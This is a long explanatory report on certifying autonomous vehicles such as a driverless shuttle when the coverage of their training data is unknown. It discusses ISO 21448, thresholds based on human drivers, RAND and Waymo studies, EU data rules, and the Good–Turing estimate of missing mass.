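# Certifying autonomous systems as safe enough when the coverage of their training data is unknown

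## What does it mean to guarantee safety when training coverage is unknown?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, that acts in the world without a person approving each action. Most such machines depend on machine learning, in which an algorithm derives a program's behaviour from recorded examples, called training data, instead of engineers writing it out rule by rule. To certify a machine is to declare, with the authority to do so and on the basis of evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in older industries have long experience in judging what evidence is needed, with good results. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would be in a fatal accident roughly once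 every 25,000 years on average.

A learned system is harder to certify because it may fail in situations missing from its training data, and nobody has a full list of those situations. "Training data coverage" is the share of situations met in use, weighted by how often they occur, that the training data represent well enough to learn from. A system with 99.9% coverage would meet an unfamiliar situation one time in a thousand. Coverage alone does not determine whether the system would handle that situation well.

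### Behaviour that comes from examples

A small driverless shuttle might run a fixed loop between a railway station and a hospital, in daylight, at no more than 30 km/h. Those conditions are its operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and hours its makers designed it for.

The shuttle's doors are conventionally engineered. Someone wrote a requirement that the doors must not close while the edge sensor registers contact, a programmer turned it into code, and a tester put an arm in the way. Engineers call this procedure the V-model because it runs down from requirements through design to code, then back up through tests that match each level. If the doors ever crush somebody, an investigator can find a written requirement that either the doors failed to meet or its author got wrong.

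No such sentence specifies what the camera system should do, because nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Instead, people drew boxes around the objects in a large set of recorded street scenes and labelled each box, and a training algorithm adjusted a neural network's parameters until its outputs matched the labels. The network now produces boxes for scenes that nobody has labelled. The National Academies write that the correct functioning of such a component "is specified by its data", and that this specification "will always be incomplete" because no one can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that a scene between two training scenes should get a response between their labels. The committee adds that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty meeting this assumption.

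Gaps in the data are only one source of error. Learning methods favour common cases and make more mistakes on rare ones. They also pick up accidental cues. The same committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Annotators draw boxes in the wrong place. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that a trained network may get even its own training examples wrong. Full coverage would therefore not make the shuttle safe, and a gap does not always make it dangerous. A shuttle that brakes for any solid object will stop for a sofa in the road even if the recordings contained none.

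### Three reasons why coverage may be unknown

Coverage is the share of possible situations that the training data includes, and nobody can list every situation that could arise on an open street. The National Academies call such settings open worlds, where a system will meet novel objects even while it stays inside its operating domain. The shuttle may encounter a kind of scooter that went on sale last month, or a man in an inflatable dinosaur costume. Recording more data helps, but it never produces a complete list, and the street changes during recording.

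Even if the operator hands over every recording, there is no agreed measure of how much those recordings cover. Counting images, hours, kilometres or combinations of conditions gives different answers. A pedestrian with an umbrella at dusk may or may not count as the same situation as one at noon. Carmakers have tried to collect all types of driving scenario, but Rueß and Burton object that nobody knows how to tell when they have collected enough. The National Academies identify a research gap in tools for specifying data requirements and collecting data to meet them. Statisticians can estimate part of what a sample misses, but only after somebody has decided what counts as one kind of situation.

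Sometimes the certifier cannot look at the training data at all. For example, an operator might buy a camera system from a supplier who built it on a foundation model, a very large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, and who keeps the training set secret. The National Academies describe some foundation models as too opaque for comprehensive verification and suggest a "trust but verify" approach to them. Secrecy is partly a matter of contract, and a regulator could order disclosure, but this would be of limited use because no inspector can look through billions of images. The inspector would also still have no agreed measure of what the data covers.

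### Training coverage and test coverage

Test coverage is the share of what the shuttle will meet in use that the test situations represent. People often confuse it with training coverage. This matters for certification because training coverage affects how the shuttle is likely to behave, while test coverage affects how much anyone knows about that behaviour.

Tests that include wheelchair users will show whether the network copes with them, even if the training recordings contain none. If only the recordings include them, the shuttle may be fine, but the certifier has no evidence of it. The danger is a situation missing from both, which is likely because developers commonly set aside part of one collection for testing. A shuttle whose recordings all date from term time, tested on a held-back tenth of them, can get an excellent score that gives no evidence of how it will perform on the street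 in August. This difference between the data and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital, whose error rate rises at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

A certifier could therefore do without any knowledge of training coverage if an independent test were large enough and represented real use well enough. This is the most promising way around the problem, but the testers draw their situations from the same world as the trainers did, and nobody can list every situation that world contains. A certifier who doesn't know how well the training data covers those situations therefore tends not to know how well the test covers them either.

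### Benchmarks, thresholds and guarantees

A safety benchmark is a stated test or measure with a pass mark. A safety threshold is the level of risk that counts as safe enough, however it is measured. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) also separates the two. It calls the threshold an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Its counterpart to the benchmark is a validation target, a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of so many hours. ISO notes that one criterion may need more than one target. Passing the endurance run is therefore evidence, but possibly poor evidence, that a system meets the threshold.

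Machine learning researchers also customarily accept much higher error rates than safety engineers do. Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said in its *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that machine learning researchers may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97%, whereas in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹". Accuracy on single images is not directly comparable to a failure rate per mile, because the shuttle's cameras capture the same pedestrian many times and its brakes may act on any of those images. But the difference in units does not account for a gap of seven orders of magnitude.

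A guarantee is a claim that holds with certainty, or with a stated probability, provided its listed assumptions are true. Three claims about the shuttle differ in strength:

- "The shuttle will never injure anyone." This is certain and has no conditions. No engineer can support it, since every system carries some risk.
- "Injury collisions occur less than once per million kilometres, at 95% confidence." This is probabilistic. It allows for failures, and also for the chance that the evidence misled the testers about their rate.
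- "If the cameras detect every pedestrian within 30 metres, the shuttle stops before contact." This is conditional. A proof may establish it for every case in which the condition holds, and it is empty in the others.

In practice, the probabilistic claim has conditions too. The National Academies describe a technique that gives each image a set of labels containing the true one with probability 0.99. That probability holds only if engineers have calibrated the method on data like those it meets after deployment. Mathematical proofs have a different kind of condition. Rueß and Burton consider an automatic emergency brake and a set S of driving states that engineers know to be safe. The safety property is EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking from any state in S leads to a state that is still in S. A proof of this property would hold for every state in S, but it would not cover a state that the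 engineers left out or that the sensors misread.

The simplest condition for guaranteeing safety is that the shuttle stays inside its operating domain. The National Academies hold that a guarantee requires this, but note that a detector for fog or failing light may itself be a learned component that makes mistakes. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) would add a duty to respond acceptably when an unforeseen event, such as a sudden hailstorm, forces the vehicle out of its domain at short notice.

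Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. It is never zero on an open street, so certification always depends on whether that risk is acceptable. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", so the threshold is a social judgement as well as a technical one.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

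Car engineers already have a scheme for hazards that nobody has thought of. The older standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a bug in the code. It assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. But the shuttle can injure someone with every part in working order, because the network does not recognise what is in front of it. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers such hazards and singles out machine learning as a case where they matter. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

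The standard sorts scenarios by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual numbering of the four resulting areas.

| Area | Scenarios | Shuttle example (for areas 3 and 4, only in hindsight) | Task for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, safe | A pedestrian crosses in clear weather | Keep it safe |
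| 2 | Known, unsafe | Low sun blinds the front camera at one bend | Change or restrict the function until the risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | Two workers carry a large mirror across the road, and the network detects only more road | Find such scenarios, and show that the risk from the rest is low |
| 4 | Unknown, safe | A parade float appears, and the shuttle stops | None specific |

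Under the standard, a scenario moves from area 3 of the table to area 2 when a developer identifies the hazard, and from area 2 to area 1 when a developer mitigates it. Koopman and Widen summarise the method this way: developers keep reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk is left.

Unknown training coverage mainly concerns area 3, but the fit is imperfect. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown and unsafe, whereas the standard uses "unknown" to mean unknown to the developers, not absent from the training set. The shuttle's engineers may know that they have no footage of snow, which puts snow in area 2 if the network fails in it. Conversely, the network may fail in a scene that is in the training data without the developers having noticed it.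 The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes that the standard does explicitly allow for unknown situations for which the developers had no learning data.

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area on the standard's diagram, such as area 3, represents the number of scenarios and not their risk. A thousand scenarios in which an unusual hat slightly confuses the network may matter less than one in which parked buses hide a child. Developers therefore need the probability of each scenario and the severity of the harm as well as a count. They must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing, "with sufficient confidence", that the risk of unknown ones is low enough. Their tests must cover the possible scenarios representatively,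 which raises the coverage problem again. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, reports that the standard does not provide the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability of occurring, and instead offers 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. A second edition was at the working-draft stage at ISO in July 2026.

### Is the problem new?

Specialists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Rueß and Burton argue that safety engineering has reached a turning point because AI systems in open settings lack four things it has relied on: a responsible human to fall back on, deterministic and hence testable behaviour, a well-defined operating context, and a correct and complete specification before operation. They conclude that the established standards for software "cannot readily be applied" to these systems. They wrote in February 2022, when ISO 21448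 existed only in a preliminary version from 2019; the full edition appeared a few months later. In 2025 the National Academies similarly concluded that putting learned components into physical systems safely requires a new engineering discipline.

On the other side, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the root cause is the open environment, which affects automated driving however engineers build the system. In their hypothetical case, an automated vehicle drives along a row of parked cars, too fast to stop for a pedestrian who is about to step out between two of them. The vehicle fails because nobody specified that hidden areas can contain people, and a vehicle with entirely hand-written software would fail in the same way. An AI-specific requirement, that the training data must contain labelled hidden areas, follows from the specification only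 after engineers have corrected it.

The two positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. Rueß and Burton themselves distinguish difficulties that come from the task, whatever the technique, from those that come from machine learning. Nolte and colleagues concede that arguments about whether a dataset covers the possible inputs are "very specific to AI-based systems", and they also count the opacity of large networks as an AI problem.

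If the shuttle's network were replaced by hand-written code of the same ability, supposing anyone could write it, it would still be impossible to list everything the shuttle might meet on the street. That problem is older than machine learning. The missing measure of data coverage and the supplier's secret training set are new problems, and they would disappear because there would be no training data. An engineer could also read the code's rule for unrecognised objects and work out what the shuttle would do on meeting one, even one that nobody had imagined. With the network, the engineer has to run tests, and can only test objects that somebody has thought of or happened to record.

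## How safe is safe enough?

Someone must decide how much risk to accept before anyone can certify the shuttle. Most proposed thresholds compare the machine with human drivers, while others set a limit regardless of how people drive. The strictest proposed threshold is more than 250 times as demanding as the most lenient.

### The average human driver

The most common proposal is that an autonomous vehicle should do no more harm per mile than human drivers do. The main argument for it is that a vehicle that beats the average saves lives wherever it replaces average driving. Governments also already record deaths, injuries and crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the US rates for 2013 as 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A vehicle can meet one of these targets and miss another, as might happen with a robotaxi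 that causes few deaths but drives so cautiously that other cars keep bumping it from behind.

People also leave many crashes unreported. Including those, Kalra and Paddock estimate 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet that recorded every crash, however minor, and had 300 over that distance would look much worse than human drivers if compared with their reported crashes, but better if compared with this estimate.

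The average death rate that a fleet is compared with also changes from year to year. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 the year before. A fleet with a steady rate of 1.15 would have gone from safer than average in 2024 to more dangerous than average in 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99. The National Safety Council, a non-profit that keeps a separate count, gives 1.12 for the first half of the year in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026).

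The main objection is that the average includes drunk drivers and motorcyclists, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the overall one. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, notes that it also covers cars more than 20 years old, badly kept roads and dangerous weather, and thinks it unfair to compare all this with a new robotaxi driving slowly on good roads. A fair comparison for the shuttle would be a human driver on the same loop, in daylight, at no more than 30 km/h. Such drivers presumably kill very few people, but nobody has a death rate for them.

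"Positive risk balance" means fewer harms overall with the system than without it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Koopman and the law professor William Widen, cites a report for Germany's transport ministry that proposed this condition alongside other ethical restrictions, which the car industry mentions less often. In practice people usually calculate the balance per mile, which makes it the same as the average-driver threshold. The literal definition is broader, and it is appealing because it counts everyone hurt across the transport system. Suppose robotaxis are 10% safer per mile but so cheap that people travel 12% further. Deaths would then rise slightly. They would also rise if passengers switched from trains and buses, which are safer than cars. But calculating the balance requires forecasting what would happen without the system, and total harm can fall while some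 people's risk rises.

### A careful driver, and a computer model of one

Some UN vehicle rules adopt a stricter threshold, the competent and careful human driver. The certifier usually considers, one situation at a time, whether such a driver would have avoided the crash. This is close to how people judge one another after an accident, and drunk drivers no longer lower the standard. But no country records which drivers are careful, so their crash rate can't be looked up.

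Crash statistics allow a rough estimate of the death rate for sober, alert drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If deaths fell in proportion to crashes, removing every alcohol-related crash would lower the 2013 rate from 1.09 to about 0.64. Removing the other two groups as well would lower it to 0.51, if none of the three overlapped. These figures are probably too low, because some of those crashes would have happened even with sober, alert drivers.

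Attention alone would prevent only about a third of crashes. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, an analysis by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), attributes 23% of crashes to mistakes of sensing and perceiving alone and 10% to incapacitated drivers. A driver who avoided both kinds of crash would still have about 127 of RAND's 190 reported crashes.

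Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has tried to define the attentive driver precisely with a computer model called NIEON, for "Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict". The model estimates how long such a driver would take to respond to a threat, measured from when another road user first does something surprising. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor called ReD, or Reference Driver, which also simulates whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both, and how the driver would keep adjusting (Waymo, 2026). Waymo describes it as a benchmark for "a careful, competent human driver".

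The research behind ReD is by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, published in *Nature Communications* with four authors from Waymo and three from Delft University of Technology. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience on which living things act so as to keep surprise low. The model repeats the following steps many times a second:

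1. It estimates where the other vehicle is from how large the vehicle looks and how fast that size is growing. Below a certain rate of growth it detects no change, as a human eye would not.
2. It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring lawful ones until that vehicle breaks a rule.
3. It computes a surprise value ε, which measures how far the expected results of its current plan fall short of the best possible ones (no crash, the right lane, the desired speed, gentle braking).
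4. It adds this to a running total, Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + λεₜ, where λ sets how fast evidence builds up. If the total is below 1, it extends the current plan by one step.
5. At 1, it compares a limited number of new plans and takes the one with the best balance of preferred outcomes and useful information.

A delay of 0.2 seconds stands for moving a foot from one pedal to the other.

The researchers tuned the model by hand on two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car drifting into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without further tuning, on a third, in which a car turns right on a red light and fails to yield. Its median reaction times there were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of volunteers in a driving simulator. It also reproduced their crashes. When the oncoming car drifted across at a medium angle, most volunteers hit it, as did the model in 82.3% of runs. Letting the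 model consider ten times as many plans cut that to 51.6%. In the right-turn situation, versions of the model that lacked either the gradual build-up of evidence or uncertainty about the other car's path avoided every crash.

This is a good result for psychology, but it makes the model an odd pass mark for a robotaxi. A robotaxi that hit the drifting car would have done no worse than the reference driver usually does. That may be fair, since there was no clear way out. Schumann and colleagues point out that an early swerve works only with hindsight, because the other car might have turned back into its lane. But a machine loses no time moving a foot between pedals and can weigh more plans, so one could reasonably expect more of it. Waymo chose to hold the machine to human limits, which the simulator data did not require.

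The evidence is also narrow. It comes from 21 or 22 human responses per type of drift and 26 per version of the junction, always with a single other vehicle that does not react. The researchers say that the model would need further visual cues to represent how drivers detect a pedestrian stepping into the street, which is the most important hazard for the shuttle. Koopman calls NIEON simplistic because it considers only what a driver does once the conflict is visible, while a good driver in a chaotic crowd slows down beforehand. Waymo says that ReD can model this anticipation, but the three published tests all begin with another driver's sudden manoeuvre, so they provide little evidence that it can.

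### Limits that do not depend on drivers

"As low as reasonably practicable" is a rule from British workplace safety law. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a new sensor would prevent one expected death, the operator must fit it if it costs £100,000 across the shuttle fleet, even if the shuttles are already safer than any human driver, but need not if it costs £10 billion. The rule has the advantage of getting stricter as technology gets cheaper, but it provides no number to test against. Applying it requires putting a monetary value on a life and using cost estimates that come mostly from the operator. A dangerous machine could also pass because nobody knows a cheap way to improve it, so British regulators combine the rule with an upper limit on risk.

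Aviation uses a fixed rate, under which a catastrophic failure should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. At 25 mph, the average speed that Kalra and Paddock assume for a test fleet, a billion hours is 25 billion miles. One death over that distance is 0.004 per 100 million miles, about 270 times lower than the average driver's rate in 2013. A fixed rate doesn't loosen when people drive badly, and airliners show that an industry can reach very high levels of safety. But aviation authorities apply the rate to each type of failure separately, and engineers argue that a design meets it from the known failure rates of parts and their backups, which don't cover the case where the shuttle kills someone with every part working.

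The table shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It starts from the 2013 rate and assumes that every vehicle in the US just meets the threshold and that together they travel 3 trillion miles a year.

| Threshold | Deaths per 100 million miles | US deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1.09 | 32,700 |
| 10% better than average | 0.98 | 29,400 |
| Average without alcohol-related crashes | 0.64 | 19,300 |
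| 75% better than average | 0.27 | 8,200 |
| 90% better than average | 0.11 | 3,300 |
| Aviation's rate at 25 mph, one death per failure | 0.004 | 120 |

### The case for a low threshold

People keep dying in ordinary cars while engineers try to meet the strictest threshold, even though that threshold looks best on these numbers. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates the effect of waiting. It compares allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any conditions Kalra and Groves explored. The totals were similar in some cases, and in the worst case waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

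RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares releasing the vehicles early with waiting until they are safer. It models 500 possible futures that differ in how quickly people buy the vehicles, how quickly the vehicles improve and how much people drive. In one, the vehicles go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles driven in the US by 2060, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the vehicles don't reach 80% of miles until 2070, by which time they have saved 580,000 lives.

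Early release does better here because people start switching sooner and because the vehicles improve sooner, as their software learns from the miles they drive. If developers could learn as much from simulation or small test fleets, the second advantage would shrink, but the first would remain. A bigger weakness is that the 10% is an assumption of the model. If a certifier wrongly approved a vehicle that was 10% worse than the average driver, early release would spread the harm until somebody noticed.

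In Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative". Kalra herself did not recommend the lowest threshold. She thought a backlash after a bad crash could halt the industry, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a self-driving company and said this had not influenced the work.

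### What a better average does not excuse

Kalra and Groves counted road deaths without regard to who died or how. Koopman argues against relying on such a count with a thought experiment in which all US cars become autonomous overnight and annual deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He expects the public would reject this, and thinks it would be right to.

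Part of Koopman's objection is about negligence. A human driver who runs red lights cannot excuse it by saying that other people drive worse. Koopman and Widen cite a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph until it was recalled for the safety defect. An impatient person might do that occasionally, but the makers had programmed this system to do it. Koopman would therefore rule out any behaviour for which a human driver could lose their licence.

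Whether a system is safe enough also depends on whether it shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. They note that the district is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls, which weakens the evidence. But the objection to shifting risk does not depend on these figures, because pedestrians have not agreed to exchange their safety for that of passengers.

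Koopman also objects to recurring failures that engineers could have prevented. One driving system was involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. US regulators look for this kind of pattern when they order a recall. Koopman and Widen say regulators have not historically considered whether the vehicle as a whole is safer than average.

Looking only for patterns would not be enough either. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. A regulator would find no specific defect to justify a recall, yet the roads may be much more dangerous than before.

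He concludes that a system should meet several thresholds at once, and that doing well on one should not make up for falling short on another. The thresholds, which do not require perfection, include positive risk balance, defensive driving as good as a competent professional's, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, no unresolved defects that would justify a recall, and obedience to traffic law with justified exceptions.

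This approach is easier to defend than a single average, but regulators could keep a fleet off the road for failing one condition even if it would save thousands of lives. Koopman accepts that his approach may save somewhat fewer lives at first, and the RAND figures suggest that a long delay could lead to a great many deaths.

### Choosing a threshold and testing it

More data would not settle this disagreement. In another of Koopman's examples, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Drivers in the US killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, out of roughly 40,000 road deaths. If pedestrian deaths tripled and all others vanished, the total would fall to about 22,600. Someone who counts every death equally will prefer the robotaxis, while someone who gives a pedestrian's death more than about 2.2 times the weight of any other will prefer today's roads. They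 can agree on all the figures and still disagree about the weight, which crash statistics cannot determine. Koopman rejects such weights altogether, which is also a value judgement.

The choice therefore belongs to whoever has the authority to decide for the people at risk, and different groups want different things. According to RAND's *Safe Enough*, Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND for help with this problem in 2019 and wanted to know which approaches appealed to which groups.

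A safety threshold is useful only if someone can find out whether a system meets it. By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. Average human drivers would cause about 0.014 deaths over that distance. A fleet ten times as deadly would cause 0.14 on average and have an 87% chance of causing none. The absence of deaths therefore could not distinguish a fleet that met the average-driver threshold from one ten times as deadly, let alone show a 10% improvement.

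Comparing an autonomous vehicle with a careful driver takes far fewer road miles than measuring its death rate, because engineers can run the comparison in simulation, one situation at a time. But the comparison covers only the situations someone has supplied, while a measured death rate counts deaths in every situation the vehicles met, including those nobody had listed.

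## Can anyone measure how much the training data leave out?

The shuttle's engineers may be able to estimate how much their recordings leave out, even though they cannot list everything that is missing. Biologists face a similar task when they try to estimate from one summer's catch how many of next summer's butterflies will belong to species they have never caught. Standards and laws already require developers to deal with missing data, but most do not explain how to measure how much is missing.

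### What developers have to show

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) lists the four properties that AMLAS users consider when they write data requirements: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Completeness is the data's coverage of the operating domain. In the paper's example, the dataset for an outdoor security camera that runs around the clock must contain both day and night images, which anyone can check by looking. The shuttle's engineers would first have to decide which of countless other differences matter as much as day and night, and under AMLAS they would have to justify that decision in a report.

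ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also treats a dataset's completeness as a property that affects safety. The older ISO 21448 requires training and test data to approximate the real world well, but Sahu and Carlan object in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (2024) that the standard gives no practical guidance on how to collect such data.

Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, datasets for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, lacked that qualification, and critics pointed out that nobody could comply with that draft. Under the final wording, a provider can presumably comply with a dataset that has large gaps if nobody could reasonably have filled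 them. Providers must also identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products covered by section A of the Act's first annex. Road vehicles are in section B, so Article 10 will not apply to the shuttle directly. The EU would have to write similar requirements into its separate vehicle rules.

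### Counting combinations

The easiest way to quantify coverage is to count combinations of conditions. Engineers list the factors they think matter, such as weather, light, road surface and type of road user, and choose a few values for each. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that occur at least once in the data.

If the shuttle's engineers list 20 factors with four values each, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A fleet that recorded a new combination every second would need about 35,000 years to record them all, so engineers usually check smaller groups of factors. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 3,040. The total is 72,960 for groups of three factors and about 1.2 million for groups of four.

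Each clip shows 190 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen clips could cover all 3,040. The dataset would then score 100%, even though a few dozen clips are far too few to train a shuttle for the road.

Combinatorial coverage is more useful for finding weaknesses. Sahu and Carlan used it, alongside other checks such as adding noise to images, to enlarge the test sets for two networks, one that recognised stop signs and one that picked out railway tracks. Both networks performed worse on the enlarged sets, so the original tests had been too easy. Because Sahu and Carlan combined several checks, it is unclear how much the missing combinations contributed to the drop.

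They also mention that the tool may suggest collecting images of sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so someone has to remove combinations that rarely occur. The measure counts every combination equally, whereas training coverage depends on how often the shuttle encounters each one. A dataset with 99% of the pairs might lack low sun on a wet road, which could make up much of the shuttle's winter driving. The measure also ignores any factor that nobody listed, such as people in bulky costumes.

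### The Good–Turing estimate

Missing mass is the total probability of all kinds of situation that have not appeared in a sample. Unlike combinatorial coverage, it gives common situations more weight than rare ones. In the 1940s, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate missing mass using only the size of the sample and the number of singletons, which are kinds of situation that appear in the sample exactly once.

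Suppose someone has sorted all the clips in a collection into categories. A singleton is the only clip in its category, so only singletons would have added a new category if they had been collected last. If the clips are a random sample, the chance that the next clip belongs to a new category is therefore about equal to the share of singletons in the collection.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let category j have probability pⱼ, and let there be n clips. The category is absent from all of them with probability (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

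Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ.

The category appears exactly once with probability npⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all categories gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pⱼ in each term. For rare categories that factor is almost 1, and common categories add almost nothing to either sum. The missing mass is therefore roughly the number of singletons divided by the number of clips. Favaro and Naulet stress in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) that this derivation requires no assumptions about how the probabilities vary between categories.

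If a robotaxi company has 1,000,000 clips and 2,000 categories that appear only once, the estimated missing mass is 0.2%. With ten-second clips at 25 mph, its cars would meet a new kind of situation about every 35 miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that human driving causes about one injury every 970,000 miles. To match this, the robotaxis could injure someone in at most about one in 28,000 unfamiliar situations, even if they never injured anyone in familiar ones. The missing mass does not measure how often unfamiliar situations would lead to injuries.

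Favaro and Naulet derive a formula for the estimate's margin of error, again without assuming anything about the probabilities. If the million clips fall into 10,000 categories, the formula puts the missing mass below about 0.33% with 95% confidence.

But Favaro and Naulet also prove that no formula can guarantee a small error relative to the missing mass. If everything outside the familiar categories has a total probability of one in a billion on one street and one in a trillion on another, a million clips from either street will almost certainly contain nothing unfamiliar. The two datasets look the same, so an estimate that is right for one street is wrong by a factor of a thousand for the other. Strong enough assumptions about how the probabilities of rare categories fall off make a guarantee possible, but a developer has few recordings of rare events to check them against.

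Certification often depends on very small probabilities. With a million clips, Good–Turing can distinguish a missing mass of 0.2% from one of 2%, but it can't distinguish one in ten million from one in a billion.

### Who decides what counts as one category?

Someone has to sort the clips into categories before counting singletons, and the same clips can give very different estimates depending on how they are sorted. An engineer could merge cyclists with umbrellas and cyclists with dogs into "cyclists", and keep merging until no category contains only one clip and the estimate is zero. Another engineer might argue that no two moments on a street are identical and give every clip its own category, which makes the estimate 100%.

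With 50 categories and no singletons among a million clips, Favaro and Naulet's formula gives an upper limit of about 0.03% instead of zero. This margin of error allows for bad luck in sampling, but not for a category that lumps children together with adults.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect of finer sorting. They extend missing mass to blind-spot mass, which is the total probability of all categories that appear fewer than τ times in the data. Blind-spot mass equals missing mass when τ = 1, but τ can be set higher because one example is rarely enough to learn from.

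Researchers sorted 1,533 five-second stretches of motion-sensor data, recorded by two people wearing the sensors. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 categories, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass, which is the probability in categories with few examples, was larger with the finer categories. They sorted a second set of 1,674 stretches from wrist sensors more finely still, and about 95% of the probability was in categories with fewer than five examples. The figure was the same for the main diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. The researchers concluded that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use.

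The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for this. In the hospital data, 95% means 261 of the 275 admissions. There are thousands of diagnosis codes, so few could have come up five times in so small a sample. Grouping the diagnoses by organ would have given a much lower figure. Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated these results from the raw frequencies in the sample, which assign a probability of zero to anything that never appeared. The 95% therefore shows how thin the existing data are and does not estimate what is missing altogether.

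Pal and colleagues' way of splitting up a system's accuracy is more useful. Overall accuracy is the accuracy on well-covered categories times their share of use, plus the same product for thinly covered ones. Suppose a network is right 99.9% of the time in the 98% of situations it has plenty of data for, and 90% of the time in the other 2%. Its overall accuracy is 99.7%, but two-thirds of its errors come from that 2%. They also suggest weighting each category by how much harm an error would do, which a safety engineer would want. In their illustration, falling gets five times the weight of walking.

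### How much data would be enough?

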